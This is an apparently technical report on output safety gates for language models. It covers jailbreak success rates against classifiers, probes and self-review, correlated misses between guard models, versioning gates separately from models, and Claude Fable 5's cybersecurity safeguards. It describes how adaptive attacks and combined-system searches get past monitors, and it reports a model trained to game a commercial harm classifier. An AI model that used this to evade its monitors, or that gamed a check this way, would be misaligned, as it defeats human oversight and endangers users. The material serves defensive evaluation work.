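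The output gate missed roughly a quarter of the successful attacks that the input classifier had let through (0.5 ÷ 2), while the pair missed about 4% of all successful attacks (0.5 ÷ 14). These rates aren't directly comparable, because the output gate received only the attacks that had already passed the input classifier. If the output gate had come first, it might have accounted for most of the reduction. The percentages are rounded and come from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Even the model without safety training gave few harmful answers, probably because the red teamers had often changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the harmful information.

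Synthetic attacks are useful for comparing sets of classifiers, because researchers can run thousands of attempts against each, but they are much less useful for estimating the risk in actual use. The team measured the 86% on a collection from which it had removed the weak attempts, so the figure doesn't measure how often a real attacker would beat the model. All 5,681 attempts use the same ten questions, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The team also used its jailbreak collection to choose the thresholds, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the classifiers work.

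The evaluation's largest gap is that it uses a fixed list of attacks, whereas a person who gets a refusal can change the approach, look for whatever the classifiers miss, and keep trying. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, which offers some reassurance about universal jailbreaks, but this result covers only the transformations tested.

### A model that reviews its own answers

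A November 2026 experiment comes closer to measuring P(M | F) directly. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) defended two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set.

Their first design used a classifier that read each request and applied extra protection only if the request looked risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 requests (39%) as safe, and those produced 73% of all successful attacks on the design. A cleared request was about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one. Some of that difference arose because only flagged requests got the extra protection, so the figure doesn't isolate how much the classifier and the model tended to fail on the same requests. The result was bad for the defender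 whatever the cause, and the team dropped the classifier.

The final design wraps every user message in markers, tells the model to treat the contents as data, and adds a safety reminder. The same model then reads each of its answers in a new context, without the conversation, and judges whether the text is harmful. The researchers also graded every answer that this review blocked, so they know what the system would have released without it.

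| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Protected prompt only | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Protected prompt and review | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Share of remaining failures that the review missed | 53% | 67% |
| No defence, up to ten attempts | 74.3% | 47.7% |
| Protected prompt and review, up to ten attempts | 45.0% | 11.7% |

The review missed 29 of 55 harmful answers (53%) on Qwen and 12 of 18 (67%) on Llama. The Llama sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 84%. Both rates are far higher than the 2% that Phute and colleagues found when GPT-3.5 judged its own harmful responses. The models and test sets differ, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that a self-check's miss rate on one test set will hold on another.

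The review was still worth having, because it removed nearly half of Qwen's remaining failures and caused only a minority of the false refusals. On 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, the complete defence wrongly refused 49 on Qwen and 64 on Llama. The review caused 16 of the false refusals on Qwen and 4 on Llama, and the protected prompt caused most of the rest.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of repeated attempts. An attacking language model got up to ten attempts at each behaviour and could read the replies. On a sample of 100 behaviours with Qwen, the full defence failed on 11 when each benchmark prompt ran once, and on 48 under the ten-attempt attack. When the researchers hid the replies from the attacker, it still succeeded on 41. So most of the increase came from repeated attempts, and reading the replies added little.

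If every attempt had an independent 11% chance, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 69 of the 100 behaviours, since 1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. The real figure was lower, presumably because some requests are hard to get answered however often the attacker tries. A miss rate per response therefore can't simply be converted into a success rate for a determined person, especially one who can easily make many attempts.

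### Four meanings of "independent"

People who recommend a separate gate often call it independent of the model. The word can mean at least four things:

- The gate has separate weights, so changing or damaging one network leaves the other intact.
- The gate has a separate training lineage, meaning that it doesn't descend from the same pretrained model or learn from the same data.
- The gate's errors don't coincide with the model's, so a response that the model was wrong to write is no harder than usual for the gate to catch.
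- The gate has a separate release schedule, so its developer can update it while the model stays the same.

Only the errors enter the formula directly. Separate weights and lineage affect P(M | F) if they make the errors differ. A separate release schedule lets a developer repair a gate after somebody finds a weakness. The table applies the four meanings to four common designs.

| Gate | Separate weights | Separate lineage | Separate release schedule | Errors |
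|---|---|---|---|---|
| The primary model, in a fresh context | No | No | Only for its instructions | Missed over half of the model's failures in the Qwen and Llama tests |
| Probe on the primary model | Yes, though it needs the model's activations | No | Yes, until the model changes | Differ usefully from a text classifier's; less clear against the model's own |
| Gate fine-tuned from the same model family | Yes | No | Yes | Probably overlap more than an unrelated gate's |
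| Gate from another family | Yes | Mostly, though public web text is common to both | Yes | Can still overlap heavily |

The self-review is independent in almost none of these senses, so it is a useful test of how much a fresh context achieves alone. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own code and actions, either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one. When models scored code patches for correctness in a new context, a working patch outscored a broken one 99% of the time. That fell to 89% when a model rated its patch in the same reply that contained it. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction if they were judging their own earlier turn.

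Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias came from where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually just written the code. Tests on stored examples from other models mostly miss this bias, so they can make a self-monitor look better than it is.

A fresh context removes both this bias and the attacker's arguments, but the model's knowledge and criteria for harm stay the same. If it answered a dangerous request because it failed to detect the harm, it will probably miss the harm in the answer too. If it detected the danger but answered because of a clever framing, it is more likely to flag the answer once that framing is gone. The high miss rates on Qwen and Llama suggest that failures to detect harm are common, at least in small models.

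### Probes, classifiers and the model's own decision

A probe could share errors with another gate or with the primary model, and the evidence is quite different for each. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of its size. They scored stored jailbreak exchanges with all three detectors and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between pairs. This correlation is 1 when two detectors rank the exchanges identically by suspicion, and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers.

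Because of this difference, averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. Combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain and took more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for every combination, but the exact weights mattered little. The gain from combining the probe and the Haiku classifier is stronger evidence of their difference than the rank correlation, because the correlation also reflects the order of exchanges far from the threshold, which doesn't affect the verdict.

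The probe and the two text classifiers had related origins. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, and its training labels came from a classifier fine-tuned from the same model. The text classifiers were also Anthropic models with similar training data. The most likely reason the probe's errors differ is that it reads activations rather than text. A developer who wants varied errors may get more from varying what the gates read than from varying which company made them.

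It is less certain whether a probe fails on the same cases as the primary model. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading harm from the activations of 15 open-weight models. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged harmless requests as often as the model refused them. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for refusals. Most of that advantage tracked the model's own decision to refuse, and some of it came from refusals that the researchers' word-matching check had counted as answers.

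A monitor that depends heavily on the model's refusal decision is a poor backup, because an attack that makes the model less inclined to refuse also lowers the monitor's score. Monitors that read the activations earlier, at the end of the user's request, depended much less on the refusal decision but were weaker. A simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmful requests better than one published monitor of this type in all 15 models.

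These monitors check only requests. A probe in an output gate also runs while the model writes. The activations then carry information about the harmful text as well as any inclination to refuse, so the probe should depend less on the model's decision. Cunningham and colleagues' best probe let about 1.4% of the stored jailbreaks succeed, which is encouraging. But that rate seems to be calculated over all attempts, including those the model refused, so the probe would miss a larger share of the model's actual failures.

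### Does another model family make different mistakes?

Most measurements of errors within a model family come from tasks with a known right answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check their own answers, answers from models in the same family and answers from other families. The nine sets of problems ranged from school mathematics to Sudoku. Stronger problem solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Models also accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers resembled their own. Additional training in reasoning made models better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own.

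*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the agreement exists without these effects. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across developers, so choosing an excellent gate from another company may add less variety in errors than expected.

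It is unclear how far these results apply to a gate. When a model gets a chemistry question wrong, it and its close relatives lack the knowledge to check the answer, whereas a jailbroken model may still have all the knowledge needed to recognise the harm. If so, related models should be better at catching harm than at catching mistakes. But they may also have learned the same idea of what is harmful, in which case they would miss the same harmful responses.

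There is little direct evidence on whether judge models are more lenient towards harmful responses from their own family. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether responses were safe, then had GPT-4o repeat the work on 150 items. Both judges rated Claude 4.5 Opus safe in 40% of cases, but for Gemini 3 Pro the Gemini judge's figure was 26% and GPT-4o's was 18%. That pattern fits leniency by the Gemini judge towards a model from its own family, though the sample is too small to establish it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families after accounting for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

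*Chain-of-Models* (2026), a study of correcting biased judges, gives a modest argument for mixing model families. When false appeals to authority biased a Qwen judge, a second Qwen model that audited it raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 74%. GPT-4o was a better auditor than the second Qwen model on three of the four biases tested.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations between errors across companies, from 0.74 to 0.82 for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

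### What shared misses cost

Suppose two gates read the same harmful responses, with miss rates p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two gates each miss 10% of harmful responses and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of harmful responses get past both. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, 5.5% get past both. For the 400 harmful responses in the earlier example, one gate releases 40, two uncorrelated gates release 4, and two correlated gates release 22. The second correlated gate still helps, but much less than you would expect from multiplying the miss rates.

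Correlations of about this size also occur between guards from separate developers. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability of harm, on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them. Of those 30, Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 and WildGuard, another open guard model, missed 16. Independent errors would have produced three or four shared misses in each case. Llama-Guard-3 missed 10.9% of the whole set, so its correlation with Jev is about 0.45. Using Jev and Llama-Guard-3 in series would have let through about 5.6% of the harmful responses, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent.

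The team also trained a language model to get good scores from Jev, and human annotators found ten harmful responses from it that Jev had confidently passed. Even the best of the larger, general-purpose models, acting as judges, caught at most one of the ten. A new release of Jev barely improved on the old one, confidently passing 29 of the original 267 responses instead of 30. A separate release schedule gives the developer a chance to fix such misses, but a new version doesn't necessarily fix them.

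Part of the overlap may arise because some requests are easier to get answered, whichever gate is used. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards and found that success on each request had a correlation of 0.62 between the runs. No pair of their seven safeguards clearly exceeded that level, and request difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation among the pairs that didn't include the guard model. An overlap is informative only when compared with such a baseline. Bayoumi and colleagues, for example, report that 73% of the behaviours that got past one protected prompt also got past another, but the second prompt failed on 60% of all behaviours, so the excess is fairly small.

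Measuring safeguards separately can underestimate how often attacks beat them in combination, even when the calculation accounts for their overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time and found that 47% of requests beat all six. When they attacked the six as one system, 57% succeeded. The safeguards affected one another when run together, and the attacker could search for prompts that worked against the whole combination.

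## What counts as a version of the gate, and when it can change separately from the model

A measured miss rate applies to one gate, with one group of settings, in front of one model. If the operator lowers the threshold or rewrites the policy, the old rate may no longer hold, and nobody can tell which rate belongs to which version of the gate unless the versions have different names.

A gate version is a fixed combination of all the parts that determine the gate's verdict, with its own identifier. Two gates are the same version only if they would give the same verdict on every possible exchange. Operators can't test every exchange, so they compare the parts instead. If any part that could change a verdict differs, the gate is a new version, even if no verdict changed on the test set.

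| Part | How it can change a verdict |
|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained classifier gives the same text a different score |
| Base model | Some gates are small add-ons to a general model, so the score depends on both |
| Written policy or constitution | A gate that reads its policy at call time applies new text at once; a constitution that only generates training data has no effect until the developer retrains the gate |
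| Prompt template | The wording around the response tells the gate how to answer and how much of the conversation to judge |
| Reasoning settings | A gate that reasons before its verdict may reach a different one if it reasons less |
| Threshold | The same score can fall on either side |
| Smoothing | Averaging over more tokens hides short peaks in the score |
| Routing between stages | The first stage determines which exchanges the second one ever receives |
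| Error handling | The service either passes or blocks a response when the gate returns no usable verdict |
| Primary model (probes only) | The probe's input consists of that exact model's activations |

Changing the smoothing alone can reverse a verdict. In the earlier example, fifteen tokens with a logit of −4 are followed by one with +8. Averaging the logits over all 16 tokens gives a probability of harm of about 4%. Averaging over the last four gives 27%, and over the last two, 88%. With a threshold of 50%, the same probe passes the response in the first two cases and blocks it in the third.

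Error handling is just as easy to overlook. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper for OpenAI's open-weight guard model of that name. The wrapper adds its own short instruction to the operator's policy and treats a reply without a readable verdict as a block. OpenAI's hosted moderation service can return an error instead of scores, and the developer's application then has to handle the error. Default settings are also part of the gate. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model reasons at "medium" effort by default, so an operator who has never touched that setting still depends on it.

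### Hard cases

Changing the threshold creates a new version of the gate, even if the classifier stays the same. Operators who adjust thresholds often can track versions more easily with a two-part identifier. For example, going from "classifier 7, settings 2" to "classifier 7, settings 3" shows that the settings changed but the weights did not. Two businesses that use the same classifier at different thresholds are also running different gate versions, so a miss rate measured for one doesn't apply to the other.

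New policy text also makes a new version, even for a gate designed to accept any policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model takes a policy and the content to judge as inputs. Its miss rate therefore depends on the policy as well as the weights. Mozilla.ai's page reports that the model wrongly flagged 44% of harmless requests in one public test set and 10% in another, but it doesn't give the policy text behind those figures, so an operator with a different policy can't know what to expect.

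Changing one rule can affect verdicts under the others. OpenAI's guide warns that adding policies to the same prompt causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy, so a new rule about gambling might change a verdict about weapons. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled a text correctly under every policy in the prompt 46.3% of the time, and the smaller one 43.6%. This measure is strict, because a single wrong label counts as a failure, but the results are a good reason to test the complete policy text after every edit. An operator can now make a new version of the gate without training anything by pasting in one of the ready-made policies for the model that OpenAI announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), five months after the weights came out.

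If a gate reads only text, putting it unchanged in front of a new primary model doesn't make it a new version, because it would still give the same verdict on the same text. But its miss rate was measured on the old model's failures, and the new model will have different ones, so the combination of gate and new model is untested.

If the gate is a probe on the primary model's activations, even a small update to the model changes the gate version, because the activations change. If the new model has more or wider layers, the old probe won't fit.

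### How hosted services number their gates

Many operators rent a gate from a cloud company and see only its name and settings. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, offers filters called Guardrails. An operator edits a working draft and then saves a numbered version, which AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes as a snapshot. The operator can compare versions on test prompts and switch the application between them. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* requires either a version number or the word DRAFT, so an application can't omit the version by accident. But according to AWS's *View information about guardrail versions*, looking up a guardrail without a version number returns the draft, which may differ from the version in production.

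The version number fixes the operator's configuration, but it may not fix the underlying classifiers. In November 2025, AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* announced better handling of code in the "Standard" tier's filters, "without requiring changes to existing configurations". It is unclear from the entry whether the upgrade reached existing numbered versions. If it did, those versions could have started classifying code differently without a change in number. An AWS article reposted as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) mentions guardrail profiles for controlling model versions and future upgrades, so operators may have some control over this.

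AWS customers can choose their tier, and *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* presents the older "Classic" tier as an option for those who need time before migrating to "Standard". A customer might stay on Classic because they have tuned a threshold there and not yet tested it on Standard. AWS's example is a threshold for checking whether a response sticks to its source documents, but the same applies to harm scores, because 0.7 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. AWS recommends moving less critical workloads first.

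OpenAI lists its *omni-moderation* model under both a dated snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which keeps its behaviour consistent, and an alias, omni-moderation-latest, which OpenAI can point to a newer model. The alias isn't a gate version, because it can refer to different classifiers on different days. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. If a developer blocks at a violence score of 0.8, the gate could change even though the developer's code stays the same.

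Using the snapshot avoids unexpected changes but delays improvements. A sensible compromise is to run the snapshot in production and send a copy of the traffic to the alias, so that changes can be seen before they affect anyone.

OpenAI's interface lets developers choose the model and the moderation classifier separately. Its example request names GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, in one field and the moderation alias in another. OpenAI lists only one dated snapshot of the moderation model, from September 2024. If the alias still points to that snapshot, the example pairs a new model with a classifier about two years older. The interface makes this pair easy to run, but that doesn't show that the pair works well. The moderation service only returns scores, so it becomes an output gate when the developer's application holds the response back and acts on the scores.

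### The argument for releasing the gate separately

The case for giving the gate its own versions and its own release schedule rests on three premises:

1. Attacks and policies change faster than developers retrain primary models.
2. Changing a gate costs less than retraining a primary model.
3. Separate identifiers let an operator trace an incident and undo a change.

OpenAI can change the policy of its safety reasoner in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use. This requires a gate that can change after launch while the model stays the same. Attackers also affect how quickly a gate must change. In June 2026, they forced Anthropic to retrain a classifier for Claude Fable 5 within weeks.

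Changing the gate separately from the model does save money, but how much depends on the kind of gate. A conventional classifier infers the rules from labelled examples, so a new rule requires new examples and another training run, which Fortune (2025) described as slow and potentially expensive for companies that trained their own. A gate that reads a written policy each time it runs needs only an edit to that policy, but it has to reason through the policy for every response it checks. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all compute. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gates that read a policy. An operator might reasonably use a policy-reading gate for a new threat and train a classifier once there are enough examples.

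Recording separate versions for the model and the gate helps an operator trace the cause of a failure. Suppose the operator updates both on Monday, and on Tuesday a user receives dangerous instructions. If the log records only "release 12", an engineer can't tell from it whether the new model refuses less or the new gate misses more. If the log records the two versions separately, the engineer can run the stored response through the old gate. If the old gate blocks it, the gate update is the likely cause, and the operator can restore the old gate and keep the new model. However, restoring the old gate also brings back whatever weakness the update fixed.

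The premises give good support for giving the gate and the model separate version identifiers, which takes almost no effort. They also support releasing the gate on its own schedule. The main objection to treating the two as independent is that the premises don't show that a gate stays effective when the model changes. A miss rate always applies to a specific gate paired with a specific model.

A new model can spoil a text gate's results by changing the mix of residual failures, as described earlier, or by writing differently. If the gate was trained on short, direct answers, it may do worse on a model that spreads the same instructions through a long piece of code. A new model also produces activations that a probe wasn't trained on, so a developer who changes the model has to check the probe and probably retrain it. The developer can still retrain the probe without changing the model.

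### What happens to a frozen probe when activations move

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tried to measure this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026). They took 10,000 reader comments on news sites from the Civil Comments collection, half of which human raters had judged toxic. For each comment, they extracted an embedding from each of two language models, Qwen-0.6B and Qwen-4B-Instruct. An embedding here is a list of about a thousand numbers taken from the model's activations at the last token and scaled to length 1. They then trained a logistic regression, the same type of formula as a simple probe, on 7,000 of the comments and tested it on 2,000.

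The researchers measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has a ROC-AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Their classifiers started at 85% to 90%.

They then left the classifier as it was and disturbed the test embeddings, to imitate an update of the language model. In the main version, they added random noise to each embedding z and scaled the result back to length 1:

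z′ = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖, where each coordinate of ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

| Size of the disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| σ below 0.01 | ROC-AUC fell by less than 5% |
| σ above 0.02 | Close to guessing |
| σ = 0.028 | ROC-AUC of 49.75% |
| σ up to 0.10 | Stayed at about 50% to 52% |

The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, while its accuracy dropped to about 52%. Its confidence was above 80% in 72% of its wrong verdicts. Confidence stays high because noise in the activations adds a random amount to the probe's logit. If the noise turns a logit of +2 into −2, the verdict flips from 88% toxic to 88% harmless, with no change in confidence. An operator who monitors only average confidence could easily overlook the failure, and finding it requires fresh examples with correct labels.

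The paper describes noise with σ = 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1°, but the turn works out to about 31°. The noise applies to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates, so its typical length is 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. By this calculation, the classifier still worked after a moderate turn of about 17° (σ = 0.01) but failed at about 31°, which is severe.

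The researchers report a similar collapse after adding the same vector to every embedding, which is also hard to explain. Adding one fixed vector should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged, and ROC-AUC depends only on that order. The researchers also say instruction tuning made toxic and harmless comments 20% harder to separate, but their instruction-tuned model was more than six times as large as the other one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tuning.

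The most important limitation is that the study simulated drift with random noise instead of using real model updates. Training changes activations in structured ways, which random noise may imitate poorly. The paper states this limitation and lists the size of drift in real updates as unknown. The study also used comments written by people rather than model responses. An operator therefore can't use it to predict how much performance a probe will lose when the primary model is updated.

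Its advice to retrain such classifiers with every model update is still right, because ordinary training doesn't force a new model to represent harm in the same coordinates as the old one. OpenAI already trains its activation classifiers separately for each model. The advice doesn't apply to text gates, which compute their own activations with their own weights, so a change inside the primary model affects them only through the text it writes.

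### Correcting a gate without retraining it

An operator may not need to retrain a gate that no longer suits the traffic or the policy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) adds a small correction layer to an existing gate. The layer reads the gate's internal activations, not the primary model's, and estimates the probability that the gate's verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. If that probability exceeds one half, the layer reverses the verdict.

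The method uses two probes, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. A wrong "safe" verdict is a miss and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false positive, and the two kinds of error may have different signs. Using separate probes beat using a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

Sandoval and Topcu tested three gates on two public sets of requests and responses, with 16,422 and 11,708 items. GPT-5-Nano labeled each item according to a written policy, and they treated its labels as the correct answers.

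| Gate and test set | Agreement with the policy | Missed harmful items that the layer caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
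| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in every row, but the largest gain came with nearly five times as many false positives. The column of caught items counts only gains. It leaves out any harmful responses that the gate had blocked and the layer released, which only the agreement figures include. The layer learned from GPT-5-Nano's labels, so some improvement on them was to be expected. Agreement with human labels improved in four of the six rows.

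Changing the gate's threshold would have helped little, because the gate had scored many of the missed items as safe with high confidence. A version of the layer that received only the gate's score caught fewer of these misses in every test than the version that received the activations. The activations contained information that the gate's final verdict didn't use.

The layer also added a rule that two of the gates had not been trained on. Under this rule, agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation even if the response contains no harmful details. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both gates then caught violations of this rule almost as often as violations of the rules they had been trained on. This is good evidence that a policy can change faster than a gate's weights.

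In a further experiment on maintenance, the researchers took recorded traffic guarded by Llama-Guard-3 and gradually mixed in a category of harm that the correction layer hadn't trained on, until it made up 30% of the items. A monitor based on the layer's error estimates raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5%. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs where nothing had changed.

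After each alarm in a separate set of 100 runs, the researchers labelled fresh examples and refitted the two probes. They counted the repair as successful if the rates of caught violations and false positives were no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift. It succeeded 79 times, usually with about 600 labels. This count overstates the benefit of refitting, because the refitted probes caught a larger share of violations than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 runs. The median gain was 1.4 points. In many of the other runs, the old probes were probably nearly good enough already.

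The drift in these tests came from new categories of harm. The method could plausibly also correct drift caused by a new primary model, but that hasn't been tested. It also requires access to the gate's activations, which customers of a hosted gate don't have. Each refit of the layer can change verdicts even though the gate's weights stay the same, so it creates a new gate version, and easier corrections mean more versions to track.

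### Counting the verdicts that changed

An operator who has two versions wants to know how different they are. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on evaluating deployed AI systems, propose a simple statistic. If gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t gives for an item x, the disagreement between consecutive versions is

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)).

Suppose an operator runs two gate versions on the same 10,000 test items, 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless, and 120 verdicts change. Then D = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%. Reviewers look at the 120 items and find that 90 changed for the better and 30 for the worse:

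| | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 70 newly blocked | 20 newly allowed |
| Worse | 10 newly allowed | 20 newly blocked |

The new version makes 60 fewer mistakes, so its accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points. It catches 60 more of the 1,000 harmful items, which lowers its miss rate by 6 points, and its false positive rate stays the same. Someone who compared only these rates would approve the update without knowing that it blocks 20 harmless items that used to pass and lets through 10 harmful ones that used to be blocked. If those ten all concern nerve agents, the operator should hold the update back despite its higher accuracy.

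With this statistic, people have to review only 120 items instead of 10,000. It also helps distinguish updates that change accuracy by the same amount. A version that corrected 60 mistakes and introduced none would have the same gain in accuracy, but a D of only 0.6%.

A low D doesn't mean that a gate is good, because two versions can agree by missing the same harmful responses. The new release of Jev, for example, barely improved on the old one. Chance can also inflate D. A gate that reasons before its verdict may decide differently when it runs twice on the same text, so the operator should first compare the old version with itself. If 40 verdicts change between two identical runs, many of the 120 differences between versions may be noise.

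The statistic can also mislead when the model changes instead of the gate. An unchanged text gate gives stored responses the same scores as before, so D is zero. The operator learns nothing about the new model from this, because the test set contains none of its responses. The operator has to collect and label responses from the new model, including its residual failures.

### A record of tested pairs

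Since results belong to pairs, the operator should record them by pair, with one row for each gate version and one column for each primary model. With invented figures, such a record might look like this:

| Gate version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Text gate 7, settings 1 | Misses 8% of A's failures; blocks 0.05% of harmless traffic | Not tested |
| Text gate 8, settings 1 | Misses 5%; blocks 0.07% | Misses 9%; blocks 0.06% |
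| Text gate 8, settings 2 (lower threshold) | Misses 3%; blocks 0.12% | Not tested |
| Probe 3, trained on model A | Misses 6%; blocks 0.04% | Needs retraining |

Each entry should include the date and the name of the response set, because a miss rate can't be compared with a later one without them. It should also link to the results of any attack tests on that pair of gate and model. If a cell is empty, the operator doesn't know how well the pair works and shouldn't put it into service based on a neighbouring cell, because the same gate can have different miss rates on different models. Text gate 8, for example, misses 5% of model A's failures and 9% of model B's.

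The record is especially useful before an emergency. Suppose the operator moves from model A with gate 7 to model B with gate 8, and gate 8 blocks ordinary programming questions. Restoring gate 7, the obvious fix, would create an untested pair, because gate 7 has only run with model A. The operator should have tested gate 7 with model B before the launch. Six models and ten gate versions make 60 possible pairs, but the record only needs entries for the pairs in service and those the operator would fall back on if something went wrong.

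## Updating the gate while the model stays the same: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's gates on a separate schedule from the model. It released the model in June 2026 and had announced three changes to the safeguards by early August.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched one model as two products. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that block high-risk requests and responses. Mythos 5 had the same weights but no cybersecurity safeguards, and it went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology classifier but with the cybersecurity one. The company could therefore remove one gate without changing the model or the other gates. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered a fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed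 about as well as Mythos.

### The gates and the safety margin

Fable's new classifiers cover four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), and frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products, the cybersecurity gate consists of a probe followed by a classifier, like the company's January 2026 system. Anthropic trained it on harmful cybersecurity exchanges, variations that imitate likely jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model works through many steps, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

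One test used ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The gate flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit them, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model may have done some of the work by then. Nobody in this test was trying to evade the gate. A bug bounty in which people did try produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round.

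Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Because the gate flagged cybersecurity tasks so consistently, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. This fallback to Opus 4.8 also made frequent false positives easier to accept.

Anthropic deliberately gave Fable a wide safety margin, meaning that the gate blocks many exchanges that are probably harmless. After restoring access to the model in July, Anthropic published the policy behind its cybersecurity classifiers. "Dual use" here means useful for both defence and attack.

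| Category | Examples | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
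| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin causes some blocks |

The margin reduces misses and also limits what some jailbreaks achieve. Suppose a request for ransomware scores 0.8, a routine network scan scores 0.4, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, the ransomware request now scores 0.6 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.3, the gate still blocks it, and the jailbreak gets only the network scan through, at 0.2. A jailbreak that lowers scores much further would get the ransomware request past both thresholds.

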